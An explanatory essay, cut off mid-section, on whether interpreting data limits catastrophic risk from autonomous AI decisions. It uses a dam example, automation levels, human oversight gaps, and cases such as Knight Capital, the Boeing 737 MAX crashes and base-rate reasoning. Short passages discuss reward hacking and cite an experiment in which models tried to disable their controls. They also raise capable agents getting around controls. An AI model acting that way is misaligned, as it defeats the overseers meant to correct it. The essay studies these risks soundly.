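# Autonomous AI decisions and catastrophic risk: does the interpretation of data limit the danger?

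## What autonomous decisions, catastrophe and data interpretation mean

An autonomous decision is a choice that a machine makes and carries out without a person approving it first. Most are small, such as a thermostat turning on the heating, a spam filter hiding an email, or a bank's software blocking a card payment made abroad. AI agents make many such decisions in a row. An agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools and acting on its surroundings. It may write a program, run it, read the result and choose its next step dozens of times before anyone looks at what it has done.

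Many people fear that machines which decide and act in this way could cause a catastrophe. One reply is that a person or machine must interpret data before acting on it, and that this step limits the danger. Interpreting data means going from recorded signals to a claim about what is happening and what it means, for instance from "4.2 metres at the bridge" to "a flood is on its way". Under this reply, the interpreter could be a person or the machine, and may or may not also make the decision.

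An invented case helps keep these questions apart. A dam stands above a town of 8,000 people. Gauges upstream measure the river, and one engineer on duty at the dam can open a gate. Opening it before a flood arrives makes room in the reservoir but floods about 300 houses on low ground. Keeping it shut spares those houses, but a large enough flood may run over the top of the dam and break it, flooding the whole town. Over the years, the dam's owner buys a system that reports water levels, then one that warns of a flood, then one that recommends opening the gate, and finally one that opens it.

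### Four stages from signal to action

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divided the work of an automated system into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. They wrote for designers choosing which functions to automate and how far. They thought this choice mattered because automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity".

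*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) defines the stages. Acquisition means registering readings from several sources. Analysis means inferring the current state of the world from those readings. Selection means picking one action from a finite list, which at the dam might be "keep shut", "open halfway" and "open fully". Implementation means carrying out the action. The paper also gives a notation for the last two stages. At the dam, X is the engineer's pick, Y is the machine's pick and Z is what the gate does. The engineer decides if Z depends only on X, and the machine decides if Z depends only on Y. Z can also depend on both, as when the gate follows Y unless the engineer objects.

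Each stage can have its own degree of automation, so a machine can do all of the analysis and take no part in the decision. The scale runs from 1, where the person does the work, to 10, where the machine does. *Human-AI communication for human-human communication* (2022) applies it to two real systems. The first is the cockpit alarm that sounds "pull up!" when an aircraft is flying into the ground. Parasuraman and his co-authors put it at level 4 for selecting a decision ("suggests one alternative"), because the pilot still has to pull up. The second is REsCUE, a tool that picks out unusual cues in a client's behaviour for an executive coach. It is at level 10 for acquiring and analysing information, and at level 1 for deciding and acting.

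REsCUE also shows that interpretation has layers. The software detects that something about the client is unusual, and the coach has to find out whether the cause is boredom or an uncomfortable chair, perhaps by asking another question.

At the dam, the system that reports water levels only acquires data, and an engineer interprets it and decides what to do. The screen shows 4.2 metres at the bridge and a much lower figure at the mill. The engineer knows that the bridge gauge reads high when branches pile up against it, so she phones a farmer who lives nearby before acting.

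The warning system now interprets the same readings, turning them into a claim such as "flood at the dam in six hours", and the engineer decides what to do. Interpretation and decision are not completely separate, though, because somebody had to set how likely a flood must be before the alarm sounds. An engineer who hears no alarm will probably leave the gate alone, so whoever set that threshold months earlier has already made the decision for most quiet nights.

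The recommending system also proposes an action, such as opening the gate halfway now. To do this, it must weigh flooding 300 houses against some chance of losing the town, which requires a judgement about what matters as well as about the water. The machine interprets the data and recommends an action, but the engineer still decides. Both this system and the warning system are usually called decision support.

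Finally, a system might interpret the data and decide to open the gate without anyone approving first, which makes the decision fully autonomous.

A device can also act without human approval while doing almost no interpreting as it runs. For example, a float on a chain can lift a gate whenever a reservoir gets too high. Its builder did the interpreting in advance, by assuming that water at that height always means a flood.

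### In, on and out of the loop

The vocabulary for who approves, and when, owes much to the debate about robotic weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), a report calling for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, sorts them by how much a person takes part:

- With a person **in the loop**, the weapon selects targets and fires only on a human command.
- With a person **on the loop**, it selects targets and fires under the oversight of an operator who can override it.
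- With a person **out of the loop**, it selects targets and fires without any human input or interaction.

The dam's gate could stay shut until the engineer presses a button (in the loop), start to open after ten minutes unless she cancels (on the loop), or open without her input, so that she learns of it from the log (out of the loop). The gate on a ten-minute timer makes autonomous decisions, because nobody has to approve them first. The US Defense Department drew the line in the same place. Human Rights Watch (2013) noted in a review of the department's 2012 policy that the official term "autonomous weapon system" also covers weapons that a person supervises.

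A person on the loop has the right to intervene but may not be able to do so in time. One example is C-RAM, an American gun system that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar rounds. A US Army publication described an operator who certifies the target, which suggests a person in the loop. Peter W. Singer, an expert on robotic warfare quoted by Human Rights Watch, thought the operator had only a veto, with half a second to use it, and that few operators would challenge what they saw as the machine's better judgement. This reluctance can be called automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other evidence contradicts it. Human Rights Watch did not call C-RAM fully autonomous, because the system carries out a fixed, pre-programmed task. But it did apply that label to any weapon whose supervision is so limited that the person on the loop is effectively out of it.

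The same gap can appear when events move much more slowly. Suppose the engineer needs three minutes to notice the gate's countdown, twenty-five to get someone to look at the bridge gauge and two to cancel. She needs thirty minutes in total, but the gate opens after ten. The cancel button works, but for any error that needs checking, she can only cancel without checking or let the gate open. A one-hour delay would give her real control without changing her formal powers.

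Sometimes people lack the right to intervene. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) gives an example in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). In 2020 the British exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but it had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm.

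The EDPS treats real-time oversight as the kind that can matter most, because a person can still review the system's behaviour and step in before its output takes effect. Human intervention here means that a person approves, changes, stops or reverses a system's decision in time to affect the outcome. Reversal is the weakest of these, because the houses are still flooded after the engineer closes the gate again.

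### What counts as a catastrophe

AI companies have published thresholds for the harms that worry them most. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) defines harm as "severe" if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting the document in August 2026, so this threshold may change. Anthropic's 2023 policy used almost the same figures, but also required that an AI model had directly caused the devastation and that it would not have happened otherwise.

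California's legislators set a far lower threshold for catastrophe. Their bill SB 53, which became law on 29 September 2025 according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), covers the most advanced AI models. According to the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill, the threshold is a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage to property. The law firm Goodwin lists some of the ways such an incident could happen in *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025), including a model engaging in cyberattacks or serious crimes without "meaningful human oversight".

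Nobody has shown that any of these numbers is the right one. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks*, asked why a threshold should be 10,000 deaths rather than 100,000, and warned that a company could argue for a higher threshold to avoid stricter rules. She also objected to the words "directly caused" in Anthropic's definition, which leave out indirect causes and harms that several models produce together. The dam example supports her second objection. If the machine wrongly recommends keeping the gate shut, the engineer agrees and the dam breaks, a lawyer could dispute whether the machine "directly" caused the deaths, because a person made the final decision. California's wording fits this case better because it requires only that a model "materially contribute".

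The companies' threshold for catastrophe matches what people fear better than California's does, because an incident that injures 51 people is terrible but well within what a country deals with every year. Catastrophic risk therefore means here the chance that an AI system contributes, directly or indirectly, to harm on the scale of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or worse.

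Frequent small harms are a different problem from catastrophes. Suppose one fault in the dam's machinery kills five people a year, while another has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of breaking the dam and killing 5,000. Both kill five people a year on average. Left alone for fifty years, the steady fault would kill about 250 people, but somebody would surely find and repair it long before then. The rare fault has roughly a 95% chance (0.999^50) of killing nobody over the same period. People learn from small harms because they come often, but a good record may be very weak evidence that a catastrophe is unlikely. The two can overlap, though. Kasirzadeh noted that widespread automation in many fields could build up to a catastrophe even if no single system posed a catastrophic threat.

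Human extinction is the most extreme catastrophe because nobody would be left to recover or learn from it, as a country can after a dam breaks. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, which the 2025 version replaced, defined catastrophic risk as a category that "includes, but is not limited to, existential risk", meaning the risk of extinction or something comparably final. But an argument that machines might kill thousands of people does not by itself show that they might kill everyone.

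### When a person decides only on paper

The recommending system looked like a clear case of the machine interpreting and the engineer deciding. Now suppose the dam's owner replaces the gauge readings on the engineer's screen with one line, "Flood likely. Open gate halfway. Confidence 94%", above two buttons marked "approve" and "reject". Tonight branches have piled up at the bridge and there is no flood. The reading from the mill would have made the engineer suspicious, but the summary leaves it out.

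The engineer officially and legally makes the decision, but the machine does all the interpreting, and she has nothing to check it against. In the notation of the four stages, Z still equals X because the gate does what she picks. But she now has only Y to base X on, so X tends to become a copy of Y. Even if she rejects one recommendation in twenty on a hunch, she will on average stop a twentieth of the bad ones and a twentieth of the good ones, which is no better than rejecting them at random.

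The EDPS calls this pattern "quasi-automation", a term from a 2019 paper by Wagner. A system that only recommends has already chosen which data is relevant and drawn a series of inferences from it. If the operator then accepts the output mainly because a machine produced it, the process becomes equivalent to an automated one. The EDPS's example is HART, a tool that Durham Constabulary, an English police force, deployed in 2017 to sort people into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final decision on custody or rehabilitation, but they frequently followed the tool. Frequent agreement alone is weak evidence of quasi-automation, since officers would also often agree with a tool that was usually right. It would be more useful to know how often they overruled the tool when it was wrong.

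The EDPS proposes a working presumption that where operators rely heavily on a system's recommendations, whoever deploys it should treat it as if it ran autonomously and build the oversight accordingly. It does not claim that every system which recommends is an automated decision-maker. A later checklist from the EDPS (2026) adds that how well oversight works depends significantly on its design and on how an organisation carries it out. That seems right for the dam. The tidied-up system is still decision support, because a person approves before the gate moves. Whether her approval amounts to human intervention is a separate question, and the answer probably changes if she gets the gauge readings back and has half an hour to make a phone call.

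### The fear and four versions of the reply

The fear is that machines will make and carry out decisions that no person approves or can stop in time, and that sooner or later some of those decisions will do harm on a catastrophic scale. Someone who answers that the interpretation of data limits this danger may mean any of four things:

1. Machines cannot understand data well enough to take over the decisions that matter.
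2. People read a machine's output before anyone acts on it, and so they can stop a bad decision.
3. A system that is unsure of its reading will stop and ask a person.
4. Engineers can build systems that interpret data without acting on it, such as non-agentic predictors, which estimate what is true or likely but have no goals and take no actions of their own.

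## The argument that decisions without human intervention raise catastrophic risk

The fear that machines might act too fast for people to stop them is older than modern AI. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, warned that people might eventually understand everything a machine did, but too late to control it. He compared the problem to driving, where a car may hit a wall before the driver can react and stop it.

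Wiener also compared supervising a fast machine to locomotor ataxia, a disorder in which a patient's muscles may work but he cannot stand up because he cannot feel what position he is in. The supervisor may likewise have a working off switch but not know when to press it. Wiener worried partly that people would not have the information they needed in time. He described a machine whose action is "so fast and irrevocable that we have not the data to intervene" before it finishes. He thought anyone using such a machine had better be quite sure they had given it the purpose they really want.

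One of his examples was war. Nobody could train a machine on real nuclear wars, so its builders would have to use war games. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points at the cost of the country's survival. His evidence from real machines was slight. The best of it was a checkers program that could beat its own programmer after 10 to 20 hours of practice. But his warning contains most of an argument that people still make, which has five premises:

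1. AI systems sometimes err or pursue the wrong aim.
2. Without human intervention, the error takes effect.
3. Speed and many identical copies multiply it.
4. Some systems control actions that are severe and irreversible.
5. Competition pushes organisations to hand over more decisions.

The first four say how a catastrophe could happen, and the fifth is a reason to expect the danger to grow.

Two recent position papers defend a similar conclusion about a narrower class of systems. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) argues against agents that can write and run their own code beyond predefined limits. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues, 2025) argues against AI that can develop its own objectives and has no responsible human oversight. The dam's gate on a ten-minute timer makes autonomous decisions, but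 it isn't fully autonomous under either definition. The papers' reasons are still relevant to simpler systems.

### Errors and wrong aims

Hardly anyone disputes that AI systems make mistakes. Mitchell and colleagues point out that language models, which are trained on text and underlie most current agents, produce false information that looks correct. When an agent works in many steps, one mistake can also cause others. If it misreads a date in step two, every booking it makes in steps three to ten may be wrong.

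A system can also pursue the wrong aim without making any factual mistake. In reward hacking, for example, a system earns a high score in training through behaviour its designers did not intend. Suppose a designer scores the dam's gate system on how many houses stay dry in an ordinary year. The system would earn a nearly perfect score by keeping the gate shut, until the dam broke. Adewumi and colleagues also cite an experiment in which advanced models tried to disable the controls on them. The researchers had strongly nudged the models to pursue a goal, so the experiment shows that such behaviour is possible but gives little evidence of how common it is.

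One objection is that people err too. Mitchell and colleagues themselves list consistency as a possible benefit of agents, since mood, hunger and lack of sleep do not affect a machine as they do a person. If the machine errs less often than the engineer, giving it the decision could save lives.

This is a good objection, and the first premise does not refute it. The risk depends on how much less often the machine errs and which errors remain, and average accuracy is a poor guide to this. The Berkman Klein Center (2026) describes a paper, co-written by two prominent sceptics of AI catastrophe, that proposes measuring the reliability of agents separately from their accuracy because reliability has lagged. Greater accuracy also does not correct a wrong aim. A system that forecasts floods perfectly but aims only to protect the 300 houses will still keep the gate shut when it should be open.

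### What else could stop an error

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the main case against this argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They think AI will transform the economy over decades and that control will stay mainly with people and organisations. They expect controlling AI to become a growing part of people's work.

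They also think control involves much more than a person approving each decision. According to a summary of *AI as Normal Technology*, it includes auditing, monitoring, circuit breakers (which halt a system when its activity passes a set limit), "least privilege" (giving a system only the access its task requires) and formal verification (mathematical proof that software meets its specification).

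This shows that the second premise is too strong. Without human intervention, an error takes effect unless something else stops it. For example, a steel block that prevents the dam's gate from opening more than halfway works at any hour and faster than an engineer.

But the block only prevents an error that somebody has foreseen. It keeps the gate from opening too far but does nothing when the gate stays shut in a real flood. The engineer who phones a farmer may catch a fault that nobody thought of. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, also disputes that control is enough without alignment, which means giving the AI the right aims. The disagreement matters most for very capable systems because, unlike a faulty thermostat, a capable agent with a wrong aim might find a way around its controls.

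Mitchell and colleagues treat the amount of control that people keep as the main factor in the risk from AI agents. They sort agents into five levels. At the lowest, the model has no effect on what the program does next. At higher levels, it chooses between paths, picks tools and decides whether to continue. At the highest, it writes and runs new code. They conclude that risks to people increase as users cede control. They based this conclusion on the benefits and risks they found in product descriptions, industry surveys and news articles, so it is a reasoned judgement and not a measurement of accidents.

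### Speed, copies and Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012 the American stockbroker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of 45 minutes of unwanted trading, according to *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US stock market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission. The case shows how speed can increase the damage from an error, though it did not involve modern AI.

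Knight's software split customers' orders into smaller orders for the exchanges. One of its functions, Power Peg, used a counter to stop sending orders once the customer's order was filled. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005, Knight moved the counter elsewhere and did not retest Power Peg.

In July 2012 Knight installed new code that reused Power Peg's old switch. A technician copied the code to seven servers but missed the eighth, and nobody checked his work. When trading opened on 1 August, orders reaching the eighth server turned on Power Peg, which no longer had a counter to stop it. From 212 customer orders, Knight's software made 4 million trades in 154 stocks, about 1,500 a second. Knight eventually lost more than $10 million for each minute of this trading.

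Knight could have learned of the problem from its own data. From about 8:01 that morning, almost an hour and a half before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. After the opening, senior staff saw a huge position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not linked that limit to the software sending the orders. The monitoring screen did not show the limits, and it lagged when trading was heavy.

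Then Knight's engineers misread the problem. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which turned on Power Peg there too.

This last mistake is relevant to a common objection to the third premise, which is that identical copies make errors easier to fix. One correction can repair them all if the diagnosis is right, but a correction based on a wrong diagnosis may break every healthy copy.

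Speed can also improve safety. An automatic limit could have stopped the trading within seconds, and the SEC faulted Knight for not having one. It also thought that double-checking the installation could have prevented the event. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight had agreed to pay $12 million to settle the charges. The case therefore supports having some check that acts in time, whether human or automatic, but it doesn't specifically support having a person approve each trade, which would be unworkable at 1,500 trades a second.

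The loss was also not a catastrophe in the sense used here, since it was less than half of California's $1 billion threshold and less than half a percent of $100 billion. A fast system can cause a catastrophe only if it controls something that can do more harm than the loss of one company's money.

### Severe and irreversible actions

Military systems are the clearest candidates for autonomous decisions that raise catastrophic risk. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) divides the sources of risk into malicious use, competitive races, accidents within organisations, and "rogue" AIs that people cannot control. Its section on races describes automated warfare, in which accidents could escalate out of control before anyone could intervene.

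Hendrycks and colleagues also retell a case from the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. The captain and the political officer of a Soviet submarine, out of radio contact and under depth charges, agreed to launch a nuclear torpedo. Vasili Arkhipov, the commander of the flotilla, happened to be aboard and persuaded the captain to wait for orders. The story is often told to show the value of a human check, and it supports that, since nobody could have persuaded an automatic launcher to wait. But the two men who agreed to launch were also human checks, and Hendrycks and colleagues attribute the outcome to luck.

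A critic could reply that organisations know which actions are severe and will keep people in charge of them, as navies did by requiring several officers to agree before a nuclear launch. This will probably hold in many civilian settings for some time. But in their essay, which is the strongest statement of the other side, Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly leave out military AI, the most worrying case, although they agree that it is a concern.

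It may also be hard to know in advance which actions a system controls. The dam's gate can only open and shut, so its owner can list the worst outcomes. The owner of an agent that writes and runs its own code cannot make such a list, and may think the agent controls only a test environment when it can reach other people's computers, as happened in several incidents in 2026.

### Competition

More capable machines do not have to be more autonomous. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) treats autonomy as a design decision that developers can make separately from capability. So the argument holds only if there is some reason to think that organisations will give up human intervention even when doing so is dangerous.

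Hendrycks and colleagues think competition can lead everyone to deploy unsafe systems, although nobody benefits from the overall result. For example, if two companies run dams and sell electricity, one might dismiss its night engineers and cut its prices. The other would then lose customers until it did the same. Both might prefer a law that made them keep the engineers, because neither can afford to be the only one that keeps them.

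Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be much slower than this suggests. In slides, Narayanan cites figures showing that about 40% of American adults used generative AI but it took up only 0.5–3.5% of work hours. He also points out that self-driving cars took decades, and that factories had to reorganise before they could gain much from electricity. When discussing accidents, he and Kapoor prefer to compare AI with nuclear power rather than nuclear weapons, because accidents at power stations hurt people nearby and caused a backlash, which prevented the kind of race that countries had over weapons.

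The AI Futures Project rejects the claim that advanced AI will spread slowly. I would put less weight than either side does on forecasts of average adoption, because just a few reckless adopters can cause a catastrophe.

Average adoption figures can hide the people and companies that adopt AI quickly. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan wrote that their argument about slow adoption concerns the labour market, and that slow adoption does not protect against misuse because an attacker can skip the process of changing an organisation. A small company with no safety department could also skip much of that process.

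The comparison with nuclear power holds only if accidents are frequent enough to cause a backlash and the companies responsible pay for most of the damage. Simple arithmetic shows how both conditions could fail.

### A model of expected catastrophes

The first four premises fit into one formula:

**expected catastrophes a year = N × e × m × s**

Here N is the number of decisions a year, e is the chance that a decision is wrong, m is the chance that nothing stops a wrong decision, and s is the chance that a wrong decision is catastrophic once it takes effect. If reviewers catch 90% of wrong decisions, m is 0.1. With no review or other check, m is 1.

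Suppose a supplier sells the dam's gate system to 500 dams, and each system decides about 2,000 times a year whether to move its gate, so N = 1,000,000. Let e be 0.001, so that 1,000 decisions a year are wrong, and let s be one in a million. These numbers are invented, and s is so small that it is almost impossible to measure directly.

| Arrangement | e | m | Expected catastrophes a year | Average wait |
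|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers catch 90% of errors | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.0001 | 10,000 years |
| No review | 0.001 | 1 | 0.001 | 1,000 years |
| Better machine, no review | 0.0001 | 1 | 0.0001 | 10,000 years |
| Better machine, engineers catch 90% | 0.0001 | 0.1 | 0.00001 | 100,000 years |

Removing the engineers makes a catastrophe ten times as likely. A machine that errs a tenth as often cancels this increase, so the objection that machines may err less than people can succeed. In general, an unreviewed machine is no more dangerous than the system it replaces if its error rate is at most e × m, the old system's error rate times the share of errors its reviewers miss. If reviewers caught only 50% of errors, the machine would need only to halve the error rate. The comparison therefore depends heavily on how often real reviewers catch errors, which a later section examines.

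The better machine could also have reviewers, as in the last row, so its accuracy alone does not justify removing them. Removing reviewers also tends to raise N, because nobody has to wait for an engineer. If the supplier responds by selling ten times as many systems, the expected number of catastrophes goes back up to 0.001. On the other hand, engineers may catch a smaller share of dangerous errors than of errors overall, and the dangerous ones determine the risk. If engineers catch 90% of all errors but only half of those that could break a dam, the expected number with review is 0.0005, five times the figure in the table. An unreviewed machine would then be as safe as the reviewed one if it made half as many dangerous errors as the reviewed one makes before review.

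The formula also helps to interpret evidence about incidents. Adewumi and colleagues cite a count by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, of AI incidents reported in the press. The count stayed below 100 for about seven years and then rose to over 600 from February 2023, soon after the launch of ChatGPT. The rise could mean that AI systems were making worse mistakes, that many more people were using them, or that journalists were paying more attention. A large enough rise in N would produce more incidents even if e were falling.

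If an engineer who costs $60 an hour spends one minute reviewing each decision, the supplier pays about $1 million a year for review. The review prevents 0.0009 catastrophes a year on average. If a broken dam does $100 billion of damage, this protection is worth $90 million a year to society, enough to justify spending half an hour on each decision, which would cost $30 million a year. But a supplier worth $1 billion cannot lose more than $1 billion, so the same protection is worth only $900,000 a year to its owners, and they would save money by dropping the review.

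They would also probably never see a catastrophe that changed their minds, since the average wait is 1,000 years. But if 1,000 suppliers of such systems all reasoned this way, there would be one catastrophe a year on average instead of one every ten years. The law could change the incentive by requiring review or insurance. Without something like that, the fifth premise seems plausible to me even if adoption is slow.

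Kapoor and Narayanan's preferred remedy, in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, addresses a different factor. They recommend investing in resilience, meaning the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. They mainly have misuse in mind, but a siren and a practised evacuation plan would also lower s at the dam, whatever caused the gate to fail.

### Errors that every copy shares

In the model, s is a fixed number for each wrong decision. This assumption is reasonable when errors are scattered across the year and across 500 dams, but it fails when every copy makes the same error at once.

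Suppose that the gate systems normally make no errors, but that once in ten years a faulty update makes all 500 misread their gauges. Each makes 20 wrong decisions over about four days before anyone finds the fault. That is 10,000 wrong decisions in a decade, or an average of 1,000 a year, as before. With no review, the faulty update has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in the model (10,000 × 0.000001), and the expected number of catastrophes is still 0.001 a year.

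But the errors now make one another worse. Water wrongly released from one dam reaches the next dam downstream, where the control system is also misreading the gauges. Emergency crews that could handle one flooded valley face dozens. If the chance of catastrophe from the update is really 10%, the expected number of catastrophes is 0.01 a year, ten times what the model predicts, even though the average number of errors has not changed.

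Review may fail in the same way, with all the engineers missing the same fault. A 90% catch rate could mean that nine engineers in ten will notice any given fault. It could also mean that all of them notice nine faults in ten and none notices the tenth, because they all look at the same misleading screen.

Shared errors are at least easier to spot. One engineer who sees something odd can phone the other 499 dams, and a fault that shows up everywhere is unlikely to be mistaken for bad luck. Installing updates at ten dams first and waiting a week before updating the rest would help even more. Knight also installed its code in stages, over several days, but this did not help because nobody checked whether each server had received it.

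### Sudden and accumulating catastrophe

The catastrophe discussed so far is a single event, such as a dam breaking. Kasirzadeh distinguishes "decisive" AI catastrophes, which happen abruptly, from "accumulative" ones, in which smaller harms weaken a society until it can no longer absorb a shock. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) lists this distinction among several attempts to classify the largest risks, and describes such classifications as fairly subjective.

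*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how catastrophe could come gradually, without a sudden failure. Governments and companies serve people's interests partly because they depend on people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. If AI systems take over those roles, that dependence weakens, and people may lose their influence over these institutions. Competition drives the process, since organisations that keep people in these roles may fall behind.

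The formula N × e × m × s does not capture this, because no individual decision has to be wrong. Suppose the dams' owners replace one night engineer at a time, and each replacement saves money and lowers the error rate. A careful reviewer might approve them all. Twenty years later nobody knows how to work the gates by hand, and the owners could not take back control, even if reviewers had caught every wrong decision along the way.

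A slow catastrophe leaves more time to respond than a sudden one, so Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that change will take decades is reassuring in this respect. But time helps only if somebody notices the trend and can still reverse it. In another of Wiener's examples, the owner of an automated bottle factory sets it to produce as much as possible, and goes bankrupt with a huge stock of unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

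## How misread data leads to disastrous decisions

A decision can go wrong because its aim is wrong, as with a gate system that protects only the 300 houses below the dam. It can also go wrong because a person or machine with a sensible aim misreads what is happening, so that the interpretation of data creates the danger it was supposed to limit.

An automated system can misread data in at least four ways:

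- A sensor is faulty, and the system takes its reading as true.
- The system ignores the base rate, which is how common an event is before anyone considers a particular signal.
- Conditions in use differ from those in training, which engineers call distribution shift.
- The system gives a confident account that the data does not support.

Bertrand Meyer, a computer scientist, argued in an essay for Communications of the ACM, a magazine for computing professionals, that failures of this ordinary kind are the real danger from AI. He seems to have written it in late 2017, since he calls the translation site DeepL new and says the world came close to nuclear war "55 years ago", presumably in the Cuban crisis of 1962. He worried that people would hand decisions to algorithms, which would sometimes decide wrongly because programs have bugs and data has errors. A satnav that sends a driver into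 a closed street is a small example. He thought the fear of machines taking over belonged in science fiction.

Meyer was ready to sign a petition against lethal autonomous weapons, but he was amazed that its list of risks included violence and oppression and left out the possibility that the weapons "might just go awry". A programmer's mistake or "badly interpreted data" could do the same harm without anyone intending it.

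Meyer was right that misread data belongs on the list, but he gave little reason for ranking it above the danger from capable machines with wrong aims. One of his own examples also makes the two hard to separate. Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests with software that behaved differently when it detected a test. Meyer repeats a suggestion that a learning algorithm could have found the same trick without anyone intending it, but such an algorithm would have interpreted its data correctly.

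### One sensor and two crashes

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners each crashed after software acted on a false reading from a single sensor. Lion Air Flight 610 fell into the sea off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people. Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157.

The sensor, a small vane on the side of the nose, measures the angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that angle gets too large, the wing stalls and stops holding the aircraft up. Boeing had added a function called MCAS that pushed the nose down when the angle looked too large. The aircraft had a vane on each side, but MCAS used only one of them on any flight.

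Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee reported in 2019 that the left vane on the Lion Air aircraft read about 21 degrees too high because a repair shop had miscalibrated it. MCAS therefore pushed the nose down repeatedly, and the captain pulled it back up more than 20 times before the crew lost control. On the Ethiopian aircraft, according to that country's preliminary report, the left vane's reading jumped to 74.5 degrees in under a second, faster than any airliner can tilt, while the right vane's stayed near 15. Comparing the two vanes would have exposed the fault on both flights, but MCAS did not do so.

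The pilots could have intervened. On the evening before the Lion Air crash, a different crew flew the same aircraft with the same fault, switched off the electric motor that MCAS used, and landed safely. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, so the next crew had to work out what was wrong while fighting the controls. Boeing had assumed that pilots would react within seconds, but a committee of the US House of Representatives found in 2020 that one of Boeing's test pilots had needed more than 10 seconds in a simulator and had called the result catastrophic.

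Boeing had warned airlines about the problem before the Ethiopian flight, and the pilots did switch off the motor. By then the aircraft was flying too fast for them to move the tail's control surface by hand. They apparently turned the motor back on to help move it, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. They had the authority to intervene, a working switch and roughly the right diagnosis, but not enough time.

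Boeing's repaired software compares the two vanes and keeps MCAS off when they clearly disagree. Neither crash was a catastrophe on the scale used here, but both show how a whole organisation can fail to catch a wrong reading. Hundreds of aircraft had the same design, and most flew without trouble because their vanes worked.

### What one alarm is worth

People can misread a sensor even when it works exactly as its makers promised. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of a missile attack on a country on any given day is 1 in 100,000. The country's detector catches 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm on 0.1% of the days without one. If the alarm sounds, an officer who knows that the detector catches 99% of attacks may conclude that an attack is almost certain, when the chance is about 1%.

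It helps to count days. In 10 million days, or about 27,000 years, there are 100 attacks, and the detector sounds for 99 of them. On the other 9,999,900 days it gives about 10,000 false alarms. So of 10,099 alarms only 99 are real. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same answer:

**P(attack | alarm) = (0.99 × 0.00001) ÷ (0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.001 × 0.99999) ≈ 0.0098**

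The alarm still matters because it raises the probability of an attack nearly a thousandfold, which is a good reason to wake the generals and check the radar. But a country that fired back because of the alarm alone would start a war by mistake 99 times out of 100.

Machines can make base-rate errors as easily as people. Suppose engineers train a classifier on 5,000 simulated attacks and 5,000 quiet days, so that it has plenty of examples of each. Unless they correct for the even split, its estimates will in effect be based on attacks occurring on half of all days. Given the same signal from the same detector, it would report a 99.9% chance of attack.

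A second detector, equally accurate and independent of the first, would confirm 98 of the 99 real alarms but only about 10 of the 10,000 false ones. When both detectors sound, the chance of an attack is therefore 98 in 108, or about 91%.

This depends on the detectors making their mistakes separately. If whatever fools the first always fools the second, the second adds nothing and the chance stays at 1%. Even a little overlap does most of the damage:

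| Share of the first detector's false alarms with a cause that also fools the second | Chance of attack when both sound |
|---|---|
| None | 91% |
| 1% | 47% |
| 10% | 9% |
| All | 1% |

A designer who wants the 91% has to show that the two detectors share almost no causes of error. That is hard to show for rare events, because a shared cause may never have come up in testing. The best approach is probably to use detectors that work on different physical principles. The United States does this with satellites that detect the heat of a rocket's engines and radars that then track the missile itself. Two programs that analyse the same satellite picture would be much less independent, however different their code.

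The base rate is also the number people know least about, and it changes with events. If a crisis raises the chance of an attack on a given day to 1 in 1,000, one alarm from the first detector means a 50% chance of a real attack instead of 1%. A false alarm is therefore most dangerous during a crisis.

### The Soviet alarm of 1983

*False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) explains that in September 1983 the United States was preparing to put new missiles in Europe in answer to Soviet ones. Shortly after midnight on the 26th, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was commanding the bunker south of Moscow that monitored the Soviet early-warning satellites when the computer reported one missile launch from the United States and then four more. The alarm was false, and the usual explanation is that the satellite had picked up sunlight reflected from high clouds.

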